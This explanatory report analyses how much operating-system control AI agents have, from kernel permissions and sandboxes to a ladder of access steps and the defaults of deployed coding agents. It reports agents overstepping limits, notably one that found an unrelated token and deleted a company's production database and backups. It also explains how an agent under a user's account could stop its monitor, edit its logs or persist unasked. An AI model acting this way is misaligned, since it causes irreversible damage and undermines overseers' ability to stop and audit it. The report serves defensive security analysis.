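# Operating-system access and process control by AI systems: where the thresholds lie, how they are justified and how they are monitored

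## What does it mean to control an operating system?

An AI agent is a software system that does tasks on a computer by itself. It opens files, runs programs and sends requests over the network, then uses the results to choose its next step. What it can access depends on the operating system, such as Linux, Windows or macOS, which divides the machine's processor, memory and storage among programs and controls what each program can access. Some agents can access only a single folder, others can access everything in a person's account, and an agent with administrator rights can change nearly everything on the machine. AI developers and governments have begun to write down how much access an AI system may have, and what evidence or safeguards must come first.

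The main ideas behind operating-system control come from the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s, when many people first had to work on one machine without trusting one another. Linux is a good example because anyone can read its documentation. Windows and macOS have much the same parts under different names.

### The kernel, processes and system calls

A running program is called a process, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps track of all processes. A process can compute within the memory the kernel has assigned to it, but for anything else, such as opening a file, sending data, or starting or stopping another program, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. For example, when a text editor saves a document, it makes a system call to open the file for writing. The kernel checks which user the editor is running as and whether that user may write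 to the file, then opens the file or returns an error.

The editor cannot skip the request and write to the disk directly, because the processor prevents it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains how, using a very simple machine. A register in the processor holds two numbers that mark off the stretch of memory the current program may use, and the hardware checks every memory reference against them. To stop programs from changing these numbers themselves, the processor also keeps a single "privileged state bit" and allows the change only while that bit is on. The supervisor, an older word for the kernel, runs with the bit on, and everything else runs with it off. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that also hands control to the supervisor, at an entry point chosen by the supervisor's designers. So an ordinary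 program can never run its own code with the privilege. Modern processors use more elaborate memory tables, but they keep this division between user mode and kernel mode, and a system call still crosses it in the same way.

### Accounts, files and the right to stop a process

The kernel decides most requests by checking which account the process is running under. The Linux manual page *credentials(7)* lists the user and group IDs that each process carries. The real user ID determines who owns the process, and the effective user ID, normally the same number, determines what the process may do. A new process inherits copies of these IDs from the process that started it, so a program that a person starts from a terminal has that person's authority, as does every program it starts in turn.

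Each file has an owner, a group, and separate permissions to read, write and execute it for the owner, the group's members and everybody else. For example, the owner of a private key might be able to read and write it while others have no access. Everyone can typically run a system program, but only the administrator can change it. Write permission on a folder includes the right to add and delete files.

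The owner of a file can also change its permissions, which makes it harder to determine what an account can reach. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this with a user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could get at a file, one must check whether he has access now, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who may make that change, and so on.

Stopping a process works by a similar comparison. A program sends a signal, and according to the manual page *kill(2)*, the kernel delivers it if the sender is privileged or if the sender's user ID matches the target's. Otherwise the sender gets an error. A single call can signal every process that the sender has permission to signal. Process 1, which starts the rest of the system, receives only signals for which it has installed a handler, so that nobody brings the machine down by accident.

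The rule applies regardless of a process's purpose. If a monitoring program runs under the same account as the agent it watches, the kernel treats it like any of that user's other processes, and the agent is allowed to stop it.

A program can alter a running process through the debugging interface, which lets it read and rewrite the memory of another process with the same owner. Some Linux distributions restrict this by default to processes that the debugger started. But an account that owns a program's files can change those files instead, and the changes take effect the next time the program starts.

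### Administrator rights and persistence

The most privileged account on Linux is called root. The kernel waives nearly all permission checks for it, so root can read any file, stop almost any process, create accounts and install software for all users. People seldom log in as root. Instead, they use a tool such as sudo, which asks for a password and then runs a single command with root's authority.

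A root process is still not part of the kernel. It runs in user mode and makes system calls like any other process, but the kernel grants them. Root can normally have new code loaded into the kernel, though, and that code runs in kernel mode, where no permission check applies to it. Some machines have settings that prevent even root from doing this.

Persistence is the ability to keep running, or to start again, after a session ends or the machine restarts. Processes do not survive a restart, so a persistent program needs something to start it again. It can be set up as a service, which the system launches at start-up and often relaunches if it fails, or as a scheduled job, which runs at set times. Only root, the administrator account, can install either for the whole machine. Persistence does not require administrator rights, however, because an ordinary account can usually create its own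 services and scheduled jobs, and can add a line to the start-up file that its command shell reads at every login.

### Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

A sandbox is any arrangement that restricts what a program can see and change more tightly than its account's permissions do. The two common kinds are containers, which share the host machine's kernel, and virtual machines, which each run their own.

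Programs in a container share the host machine's kernel, which gives them a separate file tree and list of processes and hides the rest of the machine from them. If the container has its own "user namespace", a separate set of user IDs, a program can be root inside the container without having any authority outside it. Not every container has one. The same limit applies to signals, since *kill(2)* requires a privileged sender to hold the privilege in the user namespace of the process it signals.

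A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, separated from the host by a program called a hypervisor. Saltzer and Schroeder had already described a virtual machine as a simulated processor with its own memory, data streams and region of storage. Software that takes over a virtual machine's kernel controls the simulated computer, but it must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host. A container uses the host's kernel instead of having its own, which is one reason people rate the two differently as barriers.

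### Confinement, the reference monitor and least privilege

Three ideas from the 1970s still organise most discussion of how to limit a program that nobody fully trusts.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The customer can deny the program access to everything except the data it needs, and Lampson thought designers knew how to do that well enough. But the program could still pass those data to its owner. Preventing this for an arbitrary program is the confinement problem. In Lampson's examples, the program can simply write the data to a file in its owner's folder. Less obviously, it can encode information in the bill for its services, or vary its load on the machine so that an accomplice can read the message from the system's speed.

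Total isolation would stop every leak, but Lampson called it impractical because a program that may not call any others cannot safely do even ordinary input and output. His weaker rule lets a confined program call other programs if they are also confined or are trustworthy. The supervisor cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it. Lampson also observed that confinement is a constraint on a running program, not a property of the program itself, and the same is true of AI models.

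The US Air Force worried instead about a user who wants control of the machine itself. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported a panel's work on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The panel assumed a malicious user with a legitimate account and the freedom to run any program, and it wanted conclusive proof that such a user could not gain control of the system. It proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, operate at every access, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The study treated power over another process as an access right like any other. Its sample table of access rights lists programs alongside files and devices as things to be accessed,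 and the entries include block, enable and stop.

By that standard the commercial systems of 1972 failed. Anderson went through one of them, a Honeywell computer whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own memory but suspended the check while the supervisor ran. One could reply that the supervisor is itself the monitor, but it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The second volume of Anderson's study blames the general design: if the whole supervisor has unrestricted access to memory, then every part of it has to be correct. The objection has aged well. The source code of the Linux kernel runs to tens of millions of lines, and although any one machine loads only a fraction of them, that fraction runs with full privilege. Penetration tests offered little comfort either. Every known attempt by a test team had succeeded, and in Anderson's view a failed attempt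 would have shown only that the security of the system was unknown. (The optimism in Lampson's note, a year later, rested on research designs. The Air Force panel was judging machines that it could buy.)

Least privilege is the rule that every program and every user should have only the authority the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that it limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. They offered it, along with seven other principles, as a warning for designers and not as an absolute law. The sudo tool and User Account Control on Windows are everyday applications of the rule. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* explains that both let a person use administrative rights temporarily for one privileged task.

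### The model and the harness

The language model at the centre of an agent is a trained neural network that takes in text, and often images, and produces output. A separate program, the harness, opens files and starts processes, which the model cannot do by itself.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces how open-source agents that people install on their own machines carry out a task. Suppose a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The harness (called the runtime in the paper) collects the request, stored notes such as the user's location, and descriptions of the available tools, and sends them to the model. The model returns structured text that names a tool and its arguments, here a weather service and a place. The harness parses the text, calls the tool, appends the result to the list of messages and sends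 the list back to the model, which then returns a request to write a file. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or when the harness reaches its step limit. A scheduled job can also start the loop with no user present.

Every command in that loop is a child process of the harness, so it inherits the harness's user ID. The account that runs the harness therefore determines what the agent can access. The kernel applies the same permissions whether the command came from a weak model or a strong one, and whether the model ran on the same laptop or in a data centre abroad. A more able model may still find more to do with the same account.

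Pirch and colleagues compare the arrangement to an operating system, with the model as the untrusted user and the harness as the kernel. The comparison is useful, but a harness usually lacks a kernel's protection. The processor helps a real kernel keep user programs out, whereas a harness on a laptop is usually an ordinary process under the user's account. The commands it runs therefore have the same authority as the harness that is supposed to check them. In all four agents the study examined, the software enforced file access at the same privilege level at which it processed input. Written instructions, such as a text file warning the model against some action, are an even weaker control because they guide the model's output but can be overridden by later text.

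Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, doubt that security can rest on the model itself acting as the guard, since a guard that correctly denies access 99% of the time still lets an attacker through the other 1%, and nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a rule. They also show why least privilege is hard to apply to agents. A phone app's developer can list the permissions it needs in advance, but the permissions an agent needs depend on what the user asks it to do. To post a comment on one issue in a project tracker, the agent needs write access to one comment box and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. People who cannot keep adjusting the limits tend to grant access broad enough to cover every case, often by letting the agent use their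 own account.

### An agent on a Linux laptop

Take a student with an ordinary account on a Linux laptop who starts a coding agent from a terminal, without a sandbox. The terminal starts a shell, the shell starts the harness, and the harness starts each command that the model requests. All of them carry her user ID. On a typical installation the division looks like this:

| | The kernel allows | The kernel refuses |
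|---|---|---|
| Read | Her documents, browser data and stored access keys; system programs and most system settings; the list of running processes | The file of scrambled passwords; other users' private files; the memory of other users' processes |
| Change | Everything she owns, including her files' permissions, her shell's start-up file and usually the harness's own settings | System programs and settings; other users' files; the kernel |
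| Stop | Her browser, her editor, the harness, and any monitor that runs under her account | System services; other users' processes; process 1 |
| Keep running | Scheduled jobs and services of her own | Services for the whole machine |

The column of refusals gives the student little protection. The kernel keeps users from harming one another and the system, but this laptop has no other users, and nearly everything the student would mind losing is in the column of things allowed. Saltzer and Schroeder compared information under one protection to diamonds in one vault, where anyone with the combination can take any of them, and the comparison fits a personal account. The agent can also send what it reads over the network, since ordinary accounts may open outgoing connections.

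Records are exposed in the same way if the harness keeps its log in the student's home folder, because the agent can edit files there. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a clever attacker can undo internally stored records of tampering, but in this case the agent needs no special skill to do it.

Some of the refusals in the table have exceptions. Most desktop versions of Linux let the person at the keyboard shut down the machine without a password, and a shutdown stops every process, including root's. If the student types her password into sudo so that the agent can install software, the installer runs as root. That authority lapses afterwards, but the changes the installer made remain.

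### Control, granted and gained

As a working definition, a system controls a machine to the extent that it can start, stop and alter other processes, including those meant to limit it, and can keep running. Being able to read files does not by itself give a system this control. An agent that copies the student's files may do serious harm, but the student still decides what runs on her laptop.

Because the definition says "to the extent that", control comes in degrees. The student's agent already has some control, because it can start programs, stop the harness that asks for her approval, and arrange to be started again tomorrow. It cannot control the system's services or a monitor that runs as root. An agent with root inside a well-separated container can control everything in the container but nothing on the host. Code in the kernel of a physical machine can alter any process on that machine,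 so the people in charge can rely only on unplugging the network cable or switching off the power.

The definition does not specify how the system obtained control. Granted access is given to the AI system by a person or organisation, whether carefully or carelessly. When the student starts the agent from her account with no sandbox, she grants it all the actions in the allowed column, even if she has not thought about her browser data. Gained access is obtained by the system without anyone giving it, for instance by escaping a container through a kernel flaw.

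An agent can gain access without bypassing a security control. Saltzer and Schroeder define an unauthorised act as one that goes against the wishes of the person who controls the information, and only "possibly" against the constraints the system enforces. Suppose the student's folder contains a forgotten file with the password to a laboratory server, and the agent, stuck on its task, reads the file and logs in. She had allowed it to read the file, and the server accepts the password, but nobody gave the agent access to the server.

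## Which steps separate sandboxed software from control of the machine?

Several steps separate a model that only returns text from an agent that can rewrite the kernel. The ladder below has eight steps, ordered by how much of a machine, and finally of other machines, the AI system can affect. It combines the operating-system concepts introduced earlier but is not a published standard, and someone else could reasonably merge two steps or split one.

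A step matters if it changes who can stop the process, who can undo its changes, or who keeps a record that the process cannot edit. A step that changes none of these may let the agent do more damage, but people have the same means of dealing with it. The principles for agents in Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) cover two of the three, requiring that Windows can contain an agent's actions and check them against a tamper-evident log. None of the six principles concerns undoing changes, although agents have already deleted data that people could not recover.

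| Step | Who can stop it | What can undo its changes | A record it cannot edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Text output only | The user or the provider | Nothing on the machine has changed | The provider's transcript |
| 2. Code in a disposable sandbox | Whoever runs the host | Deleting the sandbox | Logs on the host |
| 3. One project folder | The user | Copies of the folder stored elsewhere | Logs outside the folder |
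| 4. A shell or screen control under a user's account | The user, but the agent can also stop the user's programs | Backups that the account cannot change | Logs that belong to the administrator or sit on another machine |
| 5. Persistence and unattended running | Someone who finds whatever restarts it | Backups from before the changes began | The same as for step 4 |
| 6. Administrator rights | Another administrator, unless the agent locks them out; otherwise someone outside the operating system | A copy of the whole system stored outside it | Logs on a machine with a different administrator |
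| 7. Kernel or hypervisor access | Whoever controls the power and the network, or the hypervisor if the kernel is a virtual machine's | Wiping and rebuilding the machine | What other machines recorded |
| 8. Credentials for other machines | The owner of each machine or service | Each owner's backups | Logs on the other machines, often under the wrong name |

### From text to a project folder

A model that can only output text cannot start a process, so any harm has to come through a person. Someone may follow its bad advice or paste one of its commands into a terminal, where the command runs with that person's permissions, as if the model had a shell.

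Running code in a disposable sandbox starts a new process. The code can waste computing time, try to break out of the sandbox and, if there is a network connection, send requests to other machines. The host's owner can stop the code and undo its changes by deleting the sandbox. But if the code had a network connection, it may already have affected other machines, and deleting the sandbox does not reverse those effects.

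Write access to a project folder lets an AI agent's changes outlast the session. The agent can corrupt somebody's work or add a flaw to code that a person later runs with wider permissions. Programmers usually undo such damage with Git, which stores earlier versions of a project. But Git keeps those versions in a hidden subfolder of the project, so an agent that can write to the whole folder can delete them too. A copy on a server is dependable, provided the agent cannot overwrite it as well.

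### A user's account

An agent with a shell under a user's account can run any command that the user could. The first law in Microsoft's 2000 essay *10 Immutable Laws of Security* is that your computer is no longer yours once an attacker persuades you to run his program. The program could record your keystrokes, or open every document and change "will" to "won't". Backups might not undo those edits, because the good copies could be gone by the time anybody noticed.

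Actual accidents have been cruder, and an account needs no administrator rights to delete its own files. In November 2025 a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, reported that it had deleted his whole D: drive while trying to clear a project's temporary files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Antigravity IDE* page, he said that recovery largely failed, and Google said it was investigating. OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) notes that he was a photographer, not a developer.

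An agent's control of the machine depends heavily on whose account it uses. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers*, an essay on personal agents, argues for treating an agent as another user of the computer, with its own account and an explicit list of what it may access. Its reason is that people rarely share their full privileges even with humans they trust. Under the matching rule in *kill(2)*, an agent with a separate account cannot stop a monitor that runs under the person's account. But by the same rule, the person needs administrator rights, or a system service that has them, to stop the agent.

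### Running with nobody present

Closing the session stops an agent that cannot restart. To stop one that has persistence, a person must first find whatever restarts it. The new harm comes mostly from how long the agent can keep operating. It can act at night, or long after the person who approved the task has forgotten about it, and a slow error can spread into the backups.

Besides scheduled jobs, the agents that Pirch and colleagues examined use a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes them at intervals. They also store memory in text files and condense it when it grows too long. A tool's mistake or an attacker's instruction can end up in the condensed version and influence later sessions. Removing the scheduled job would then leave the mistake or instruction in the memory files.

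An agent can also have an unintended effect on when a machine runs. Microsoft's list of known issues for its preview says that Windows will not go to sleep while Copilot, the company's assistant, has an active conversation.

### Administrator rights and the kernel

With administrator rights, an agent can harm everyone who uses the machine and switch off security software. It can get this power without the root password. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* puts membership of the group that controls Docker, a container tool, in the same class as sudo, because a member can normally use Docker to act as root on the host.

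All three answers get worse at this step. According to Microsoft's sixth law, an untrustworthy administrator can negate every other security measure and, worst of all, hide what they did. Microsoft advised storing a system's audit data on a second system with a different administrator. The company had dishonest employees in mind, but an agent with root access can tamper with a local log in the same way.

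Code in the kernel can also falsify what the machine reports about itself. The kernel supplies the list of running processes and the contents of every file, so a person who logs in to investigate cannot tell whether either is complete. An agent that controls a hypervisor can do the same to every virtual machine on the host.

### Credentials for other machines

Credentials are passwords, keys and tokens (strings that a program presents in place of a password). They come last among the steps because they extend control beyond the machine, but an agent may find them much earlier.

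In April 2026 a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, and the backups stored with it. According to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent was doing a routine task when it met a credential mismatch in the company's test environment. It searched the code, found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the data in one request to the hosting company. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. Some details come from the agent's own account of its actions, so The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises treating them with skepticism.

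According to this account, the agent needed to read project files and send one network request to delete the data. Stopping its process ten seconds later would not have prevented the deletion. PocketOS could not undo the deletion itself and relied on a three-month-old backup until its hosting company, Railway, restored the data from off-site copies, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*.

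Records also become less useful when an agent uses a borrowed password. According to Microsoft's fifth law, an operating system treats anyone who logs on with your password as you, so they can do something malicious and leave you with the blame. Even if the agent can't edit a server's log, its actions will be recorded there under the name of the password's owner.

### Why screen control reaches nearly as far as a shell

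Some agents have no shell. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model returns a click or some text to type, and the harness passes this to the operating system as mouse or keyboard input. The application that receives the input then opens, moves or deletes files under the user's account. When an agent deletes a file this way, the kernel receives only a request from the user's file manager to delete a file that belongs to the user.

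*Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, Anthropic's instructions for Claude's screen control on the Mac, describes an approval prompt that labels terminals and code editors "Equivalent to shell access". The prompt also warns that Finder, the Mac's file manager, can read or write any file, and that System Settings can change system settings. The user can approve all of these apps. Even after approval, Claude can click in a terminal but not type, and it can view a browser or trading platform but not operate it.

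Limits on single applications do not fully contain an agent, because applications can open one another. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* gives the example of a link in an email, which may open in Chrome even if the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but cannot stop the link from opening. Rules about clicks do not work well either. Christodorescu and colleagues call them brittle, because a click at the same spot on the screen may open a photo or confirm a payment. They describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that instead checks the browser's requests to websites, since an order has to leave the browser as a request whichever clicks led to it.

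Control of the screen also lets an agent use accounts whose passwords it never sees. If the user's mail program is open, the agent can send mail in her name. It can also read any messages and notifications that appear.

Consent prompts that need only a click are a weak barrier. In Microsoft's *There's only so much you can do to stop running code* (2011), a developer responds to a reader who asked whether Windows could use a Captcha, a picture of distorted text, to stop programs from clicking "Install anyway" on an unsigned driver. The developer replies that this would shut out people who have poor eyesight or do not know the Latin alphabet. Models that can read a screen have since made the idea even weaker. A prompt for a password that the agent does not have is a better barrier.

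Screen control is slow, which makes it impractical for tasks such as searching ten thousand files, and it requires the machine to be awake. A person who is present can watch the work and, in Anthropic's command-line version, press Esc to abort it. That makes a screen agent easier to stop than a shell agent, as long as someone is watching. In Cowork on recent Macs, however, Claude works in background windows by default. Files deleted by a screen agent are also no easier to recover than files deleted by a shell agent.

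### Root on an empty machine, or an ordinary account on a full one

The ladder orders steps by how much control they give, but a lower step can be more dangerous than a higher one. For example, an agent with root in a disposable virtual machine that has no network connection, shared folders or stored passwords can do less harm than an agent with an ordinary account on a developer's laptop, where the browser stays logged in and saved keys give access to the company's code and servers.

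In the virtual machine, the agent can replace the kernel, delete every file and falsify every log, but deleting the virtual machine removes all of these changes. The logs inside it are worthless as evidence, but the host can record what goes in and out. To do harm outside, the agent would have to get through the hypervisor. Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* lists the boundaries in Windows that the company intends to repair when someone finds a way through them. The list includes the boundary around a virtual machine but not the one around a Windows container that shares the host's kernel.

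The agent on the laptop can publish the company's code, delete its servers, or alter a program that customers will download, all without access to the kernel or other users' files. Killing the process would not undo any of these actions. Most companies would be wise to worry more about the laptop, even though its agent is two steps lower on the ladder.

Small changes can reverse the comparison. A network connection or a shared folder would give the agent in the virtual machine something to reach, and a model that is good at finding hypervisor flaws would make the machine's isolation less reliable. More privilege reliably means more danger only when the machine and its contents stay the same. On one laptop, root can do everything an ordinary account can do and more. Comparing two machines also requires knowing what each one holds and what it can connect to.

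### Four places for the decisive line

A developer or regulator may still want a single line beyond which an agent needs special approval. The earliest plausible place for it is access to a person's own account, through either a shell or the screen. The student's laptop and the lost D: drive show how much is exposed there. However, Microsoft has softened its first law of security since 2000. In the newer version, given in Microsoft's *The immutable laws of security*, running an attacker's program means that "it's not solely your computer anymore", and only altering the operating system makes it "not your computer anymore". The older wording suited older machines. On Windows 98, according to Microsoft's *Revisiting the 10 Immutable Laws of Security, Part 1*, any program had full control of the computer.

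Most useful agents have already crossed this line. A coding agent has to run commands to test its code, and if every product that does so needs special approval, the approval will become a formality. The line also makes no distinction between a spare account with one folder in it and the account of a developer who can delete live servers. Narrowing it to accounts that hold working credentials or the only copy of something important would make it a better rule but a harder one to apply, because people may not know what their credentials allow. The people at PocketOS, for example, did not know what the token in their own code could do.

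Someone who cares most about being able to stop the agent would more naturally draw the line at persistence, because once an agent can restart itself, a person may close the session and wrongly believe she has stopped it. But the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds and needed no persistence. Backup tools, chat programs and update checkers also start themselves, and an agent that runs each day to sort one folder poses little threat. The line makes more sense for persistence that nobody asked for. An agent that installs a scheduled job unasked has gone beyond its task, even if its account was allowed to create one.

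Administrator rights are the traditional line. The operating system already enforces it, so an outsider can check which side an agent is on, and all three answers change there. Microsoft uses this line for Windows agents, which get "a separate standard account" (Microsoft, *Securing AI agents on Windows*, 2025). The line is less clear on many home computers, where the owner's everyday account is an administrator account and only the User Account Control prompt keeps programs from getting administrator rights. Microsoft classes that prompt as an additional protection and does not promise to fix ways around it.

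The classic objection to this line is a 2013 cartoon, transcribed in explain xkcd's *1200*, which shows a user account linked to photos, email, PayPal and a bank, next to an administrator account covered in spikes. A thief who takes the laptop while its owner is logged in can read his mail and take his money, but "at least they can't install drivers without my permission". Peter Maxwell replied on the blog of the security writer Bruce Schneier (2013) that separate accounts were never meant to protect against theft, but to keep an attacker who has exploited one flaw from installing a key-logger or reading the memory of other processes and the kernel. The key-logger is a poor example, because Microsoft's first law lists recording keystrokes among the things any program might do. The rest of his reply applies even better to an agent than to a thief, because an agent may share the machine with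 the software that monitors it. Administrator rights are a poor measure of how much harm an agent can do, but they largely determine whether local monitors and logs stay intact.

Kernel access is the last of the four steps. The argument for setting the threshold there is that every control inside the machine depends on the kernel, so only outside controls remain once the kernel is compromised. One objection is that the agent could already have taken the files, the passwords and the logs by then. Another is that there is often no boundary between administrator access and kernel access. Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer who blogs as mjg59, writes that the boundary between root and the kernel "has been very porous". Microsoft says that administrator-to-kernel is not a security boundary for the main Windows kernel, since administrators can disable security features and uninstall updates.

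Both systems now offer ways to make the line firmer. Linux has an optional feature called lockdown, which, according to Linux man-pages' *kernel_lockdown(7)*, is designed to prevent changes to the running kernel while still letting drivers load. A stricter mode also stops root from reading secrets in the kernel's memory, but it blocks tools for tracing what a system is doing. Garrett (mjg59), who worked on lockdown for seven years, recommends against the stricter mode for general-purpose versions of Linux. Windows has a separate Secure Kernel, to which Microsoft's exception for administrators does not apply. Anyone who draws the line at the kernel therefore has to specify how the machine is set up, because an agent with root on a Linux laptop without lockdown can cross it at any time.

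## How much of the machine do deployed agents already control?

An agent installed on a personal computer usually starts on the fourth step of the ladder, with the account of the person who installed it. Several products also reach the fifth step, because they keep working when nobody is present. They get administrator rights only if the account that starts them has them, but many hold passwords and keys for other services from the first day.

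### What the products get by default

Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex CLI (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google) are coding agents that a programmer starts from a terminal. Each runs as an ordinary process under that programmer's user account. All three have some way of keeping the agent's changes inside the project folder, but each enforces that limit in a different place.

Claude Code limits file access mainly by asking the user for permission. According to Anthropic, in Manual mode it prompts the user before its file tools read or write outside the folder where it started. Because the boundary is only a prompt, a shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere the account can. An earlier version of Anthropic's security page described writes as "strictly confined to the project scope", which overstated the protection a prompt provides. The same page describes a mode that approves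 in advance both edits and commands that move, copy or delete files in the project folder.

The user can also turn on a sandbox for shell commands. According to Anthropic's instructions, sandboxed commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, and they need approval to connect to a new network address. In one of the sandbox's two modes, they run without a permission prompt. A University of Vermont guide explains that Claude Code checks permission rules before a tool runs, while the kernel enforces the sandbox, but only on shell commands and the programs they start. The sandbox does not cover the built-in tool for reading files, so a user who wants to hide a folder completely has to block it in both the permission rules and the sandbox.

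*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested all three products and found that Codex CLI and Gemini CLI restrict the agent differently from Claude Code. Codex CLI confines the agent with a kernel sandbox unless the user chooses bypass mode, which switches the checks off. Gemini CLI checks file paths in the code of its file tool. Claude Code can run tasks on a schedule, while Gemini CLI has only partial support for scheduling and Codex CLI has none. This difference matters less than it seems because any agent with an unconfined shell can create a scheduled job through the operating system.

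Li and colleagues also surveyed two open platforms that keep the agent away from the user's files. OpenHands gives the agent a workspace in a container and can start work on a schedule or in response to an event. AutoGPT, one of the first widely discussed agents, has become a tool for building automated workflows. Its file and shell commands run in a remote sandbox.

Personal assistants get the most access. OpenClaw, released in November 2025, runs continuously on its owner's machine and takes instructions through a messaging app. Pirch and colleagues report that it runs as a user on the host, with a shell and no sandbox by default. It also needs the owner's keys for mail, calendars and anything else it manages, so it starts with much of the access on the ladder's eighth step. Pirch and colleagues compare OpenClaw with three similar assistants. IronClaw runs each tool in a sandbox limited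 to one workspace. Nanobot's sandbox works only on Linux, so its developers leave it off by default. NemoClaw, made by Nvidia, puts a complete OpenClaw inside a container, filters its network traffic and makes some folders read-only.

| Agent | Default limit on files | Works unattended | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Permission prompt | If the user schedules a task | 4, or about 3 with the sandbox on |
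| Codex CLI | Kernel sandbox | No scheduling of its own | 3 |
| Gemini CLI | Check in the file tool | Partly | 4 |
| OpenHands | Container | Yes | Between 2 and 3 |
| AutoGPT | Remote sandbox | Yes | 2 |
| OpenClaw | No sandbox | Yes | 5, with credentials from 8 |
| Nanobot | Sandbox is off | Yes | 5 |
| IronClaw | Sandbox around each tool | Yes | 3 |
| NemoClaw | Container | Yes | Between 2 and 3 |

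The ladder does not fit every row neatly. It puts unattended operation after access to an account, but OpenHands, AutoGPT, IronClaw and NemoClaw run unattended without full access to anyone's account.

Desktop agents that work through the screen are on the fourth step. Claude's screen control on the Mac runs in the user's own session and stops when the machine sleeps. Microsoft gives agents on Windows a separate account. This is still fourth-step access, but the account starts out nearly empty, and the kernel blocks the agent from the user's private files until someone shares them.

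### The agent as an operating system

*Ring-0 by Default* takes its title from ring 0, the processor privilege level at which the kernel runs. Li and colleagues use the term to mean that there is no lower level inside the agent for input it should not trust. The user's request, the text of a web page and the output of a tool all reach the same model, and whatever the model returns runs with the user's full authority. Every agent in the table is an ordinary program whose requests the kernel can refuse, so none of them literally runs in ring 0.

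Under one definition, an agent counts as an operating system if it meets three conditions. First, it divides the host's processes, files, connections and memory among several activities, such as the main task, background jobs and helper agents. Second, those activities can reach outside resources only through an interface the agent controls. Third, it keeps state across sessions, so one session can affect what it does in later ones. A chatbot meets none of these conditions, and a simple tool-using model meets only the second. OpenHands, AutoGPT and the three coding agents meet all three.

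These are loose conditions, and a web browser would arguably meet them too. But a rough likeness is enough for Li and colleagues, who mainly ask which protections came along with the functions. They mention an earlier study of "super apps", phone apps that host other companies' small programs. Those apps had also come to resemble operating systems, and their makers had built thirteen protections for that role. Agents acquired the functions in about three years, and Li and colleagues think the protections lagged because developers treated the model as a cooperative part of the system. Operating-system designers, by contrast, assume that a running program may be hostile.

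To find what is missing, the team used standard operating-systems textbooks to list 116 mechanisms in 19 subsystems, such as processes, files, networking and time. They looked for a counterpart to each one in the five products' documentation, in source code and in the research literature, then gave each mechanism a verdict. They treated the model itself as the processor and left it out, so the map covers only the software around it.

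| Verdict | Meaning | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Carried over with the same behaviour | 11 | Reading a file |
| Degraded | Present, but nothing reliably enforces its limits: the model may ignore them, or another route may avoid the check | 26 | Keeping file access inside the project |
| Missing | No counterpart | 65 | A memory limit for each task |
| Mutated | Present, but it works differently | 14 | Resuming a session, which restores the text but not the running programs |

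These four add up to 116. Li and colleagues list a fifth verdict, "novel", for problems that operating systems never had, and report nine cases. All nine are second labels on mechanisms already in the table, of which six are missing, two mutated and one degraded. One is the missing limit on tokens, the units in which providers bill for a model's work. A runaway task uses up computing power on any machine, but an agent's runaway task also runs up a bill for tokens.

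Of the 11 mechanisms that carried over intact, seven are ordinary functions and only four are protections, all of which act at the border between the agent and the host. All six mechanisms for limiting and accounting for resources are missing, as are nine of the 12 for files. The paper's main claim, that functions carried over and protections did not, seems right on this evidence.

The figure of 65 is only a rough measure of what is missing, however. Five of the missing entries, including crash reports and error codes, simply refer to another entry in the list, so the map counts some gaps twice. It also gives a debugger the same weight as a privilege boundary. The host's operating system already supplies many of the missing items. For example, an administrator can cap an agent's memory or disk space from outside, as for any other program. Li and colleagues accept this but leave the verdicts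 unchanged, because a limit on the whole agent does not separate one task from another inside it.

Li and colleagues' map does help to sort attacks. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page or file, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Li and colleagues treat this as an old problem, in which outside data takes over a program that holds someone else's authority. They treat poisoning an agent's stored notes as tampering with an unprotected file. The remedies from operating systems should largely apply to both. Li and colleagues single out five problems where those remedies do not transfer directly: a log that the agent itself writes, a resumed session that does not check what it loads, the lack of a reliable clock, errors that arrive as ordinary text, and tokens that cost money.

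The clock is the best reason to work from a textbook list, because surveys of attacks on agents have no category for time. They omit it because nobody attacks a chatbot through its clock. But an agent may have to decide whether a certificate has expired or a ban on new releases has ended, and it learns the date from text it is given.

### Thirteen experiments on coding agents

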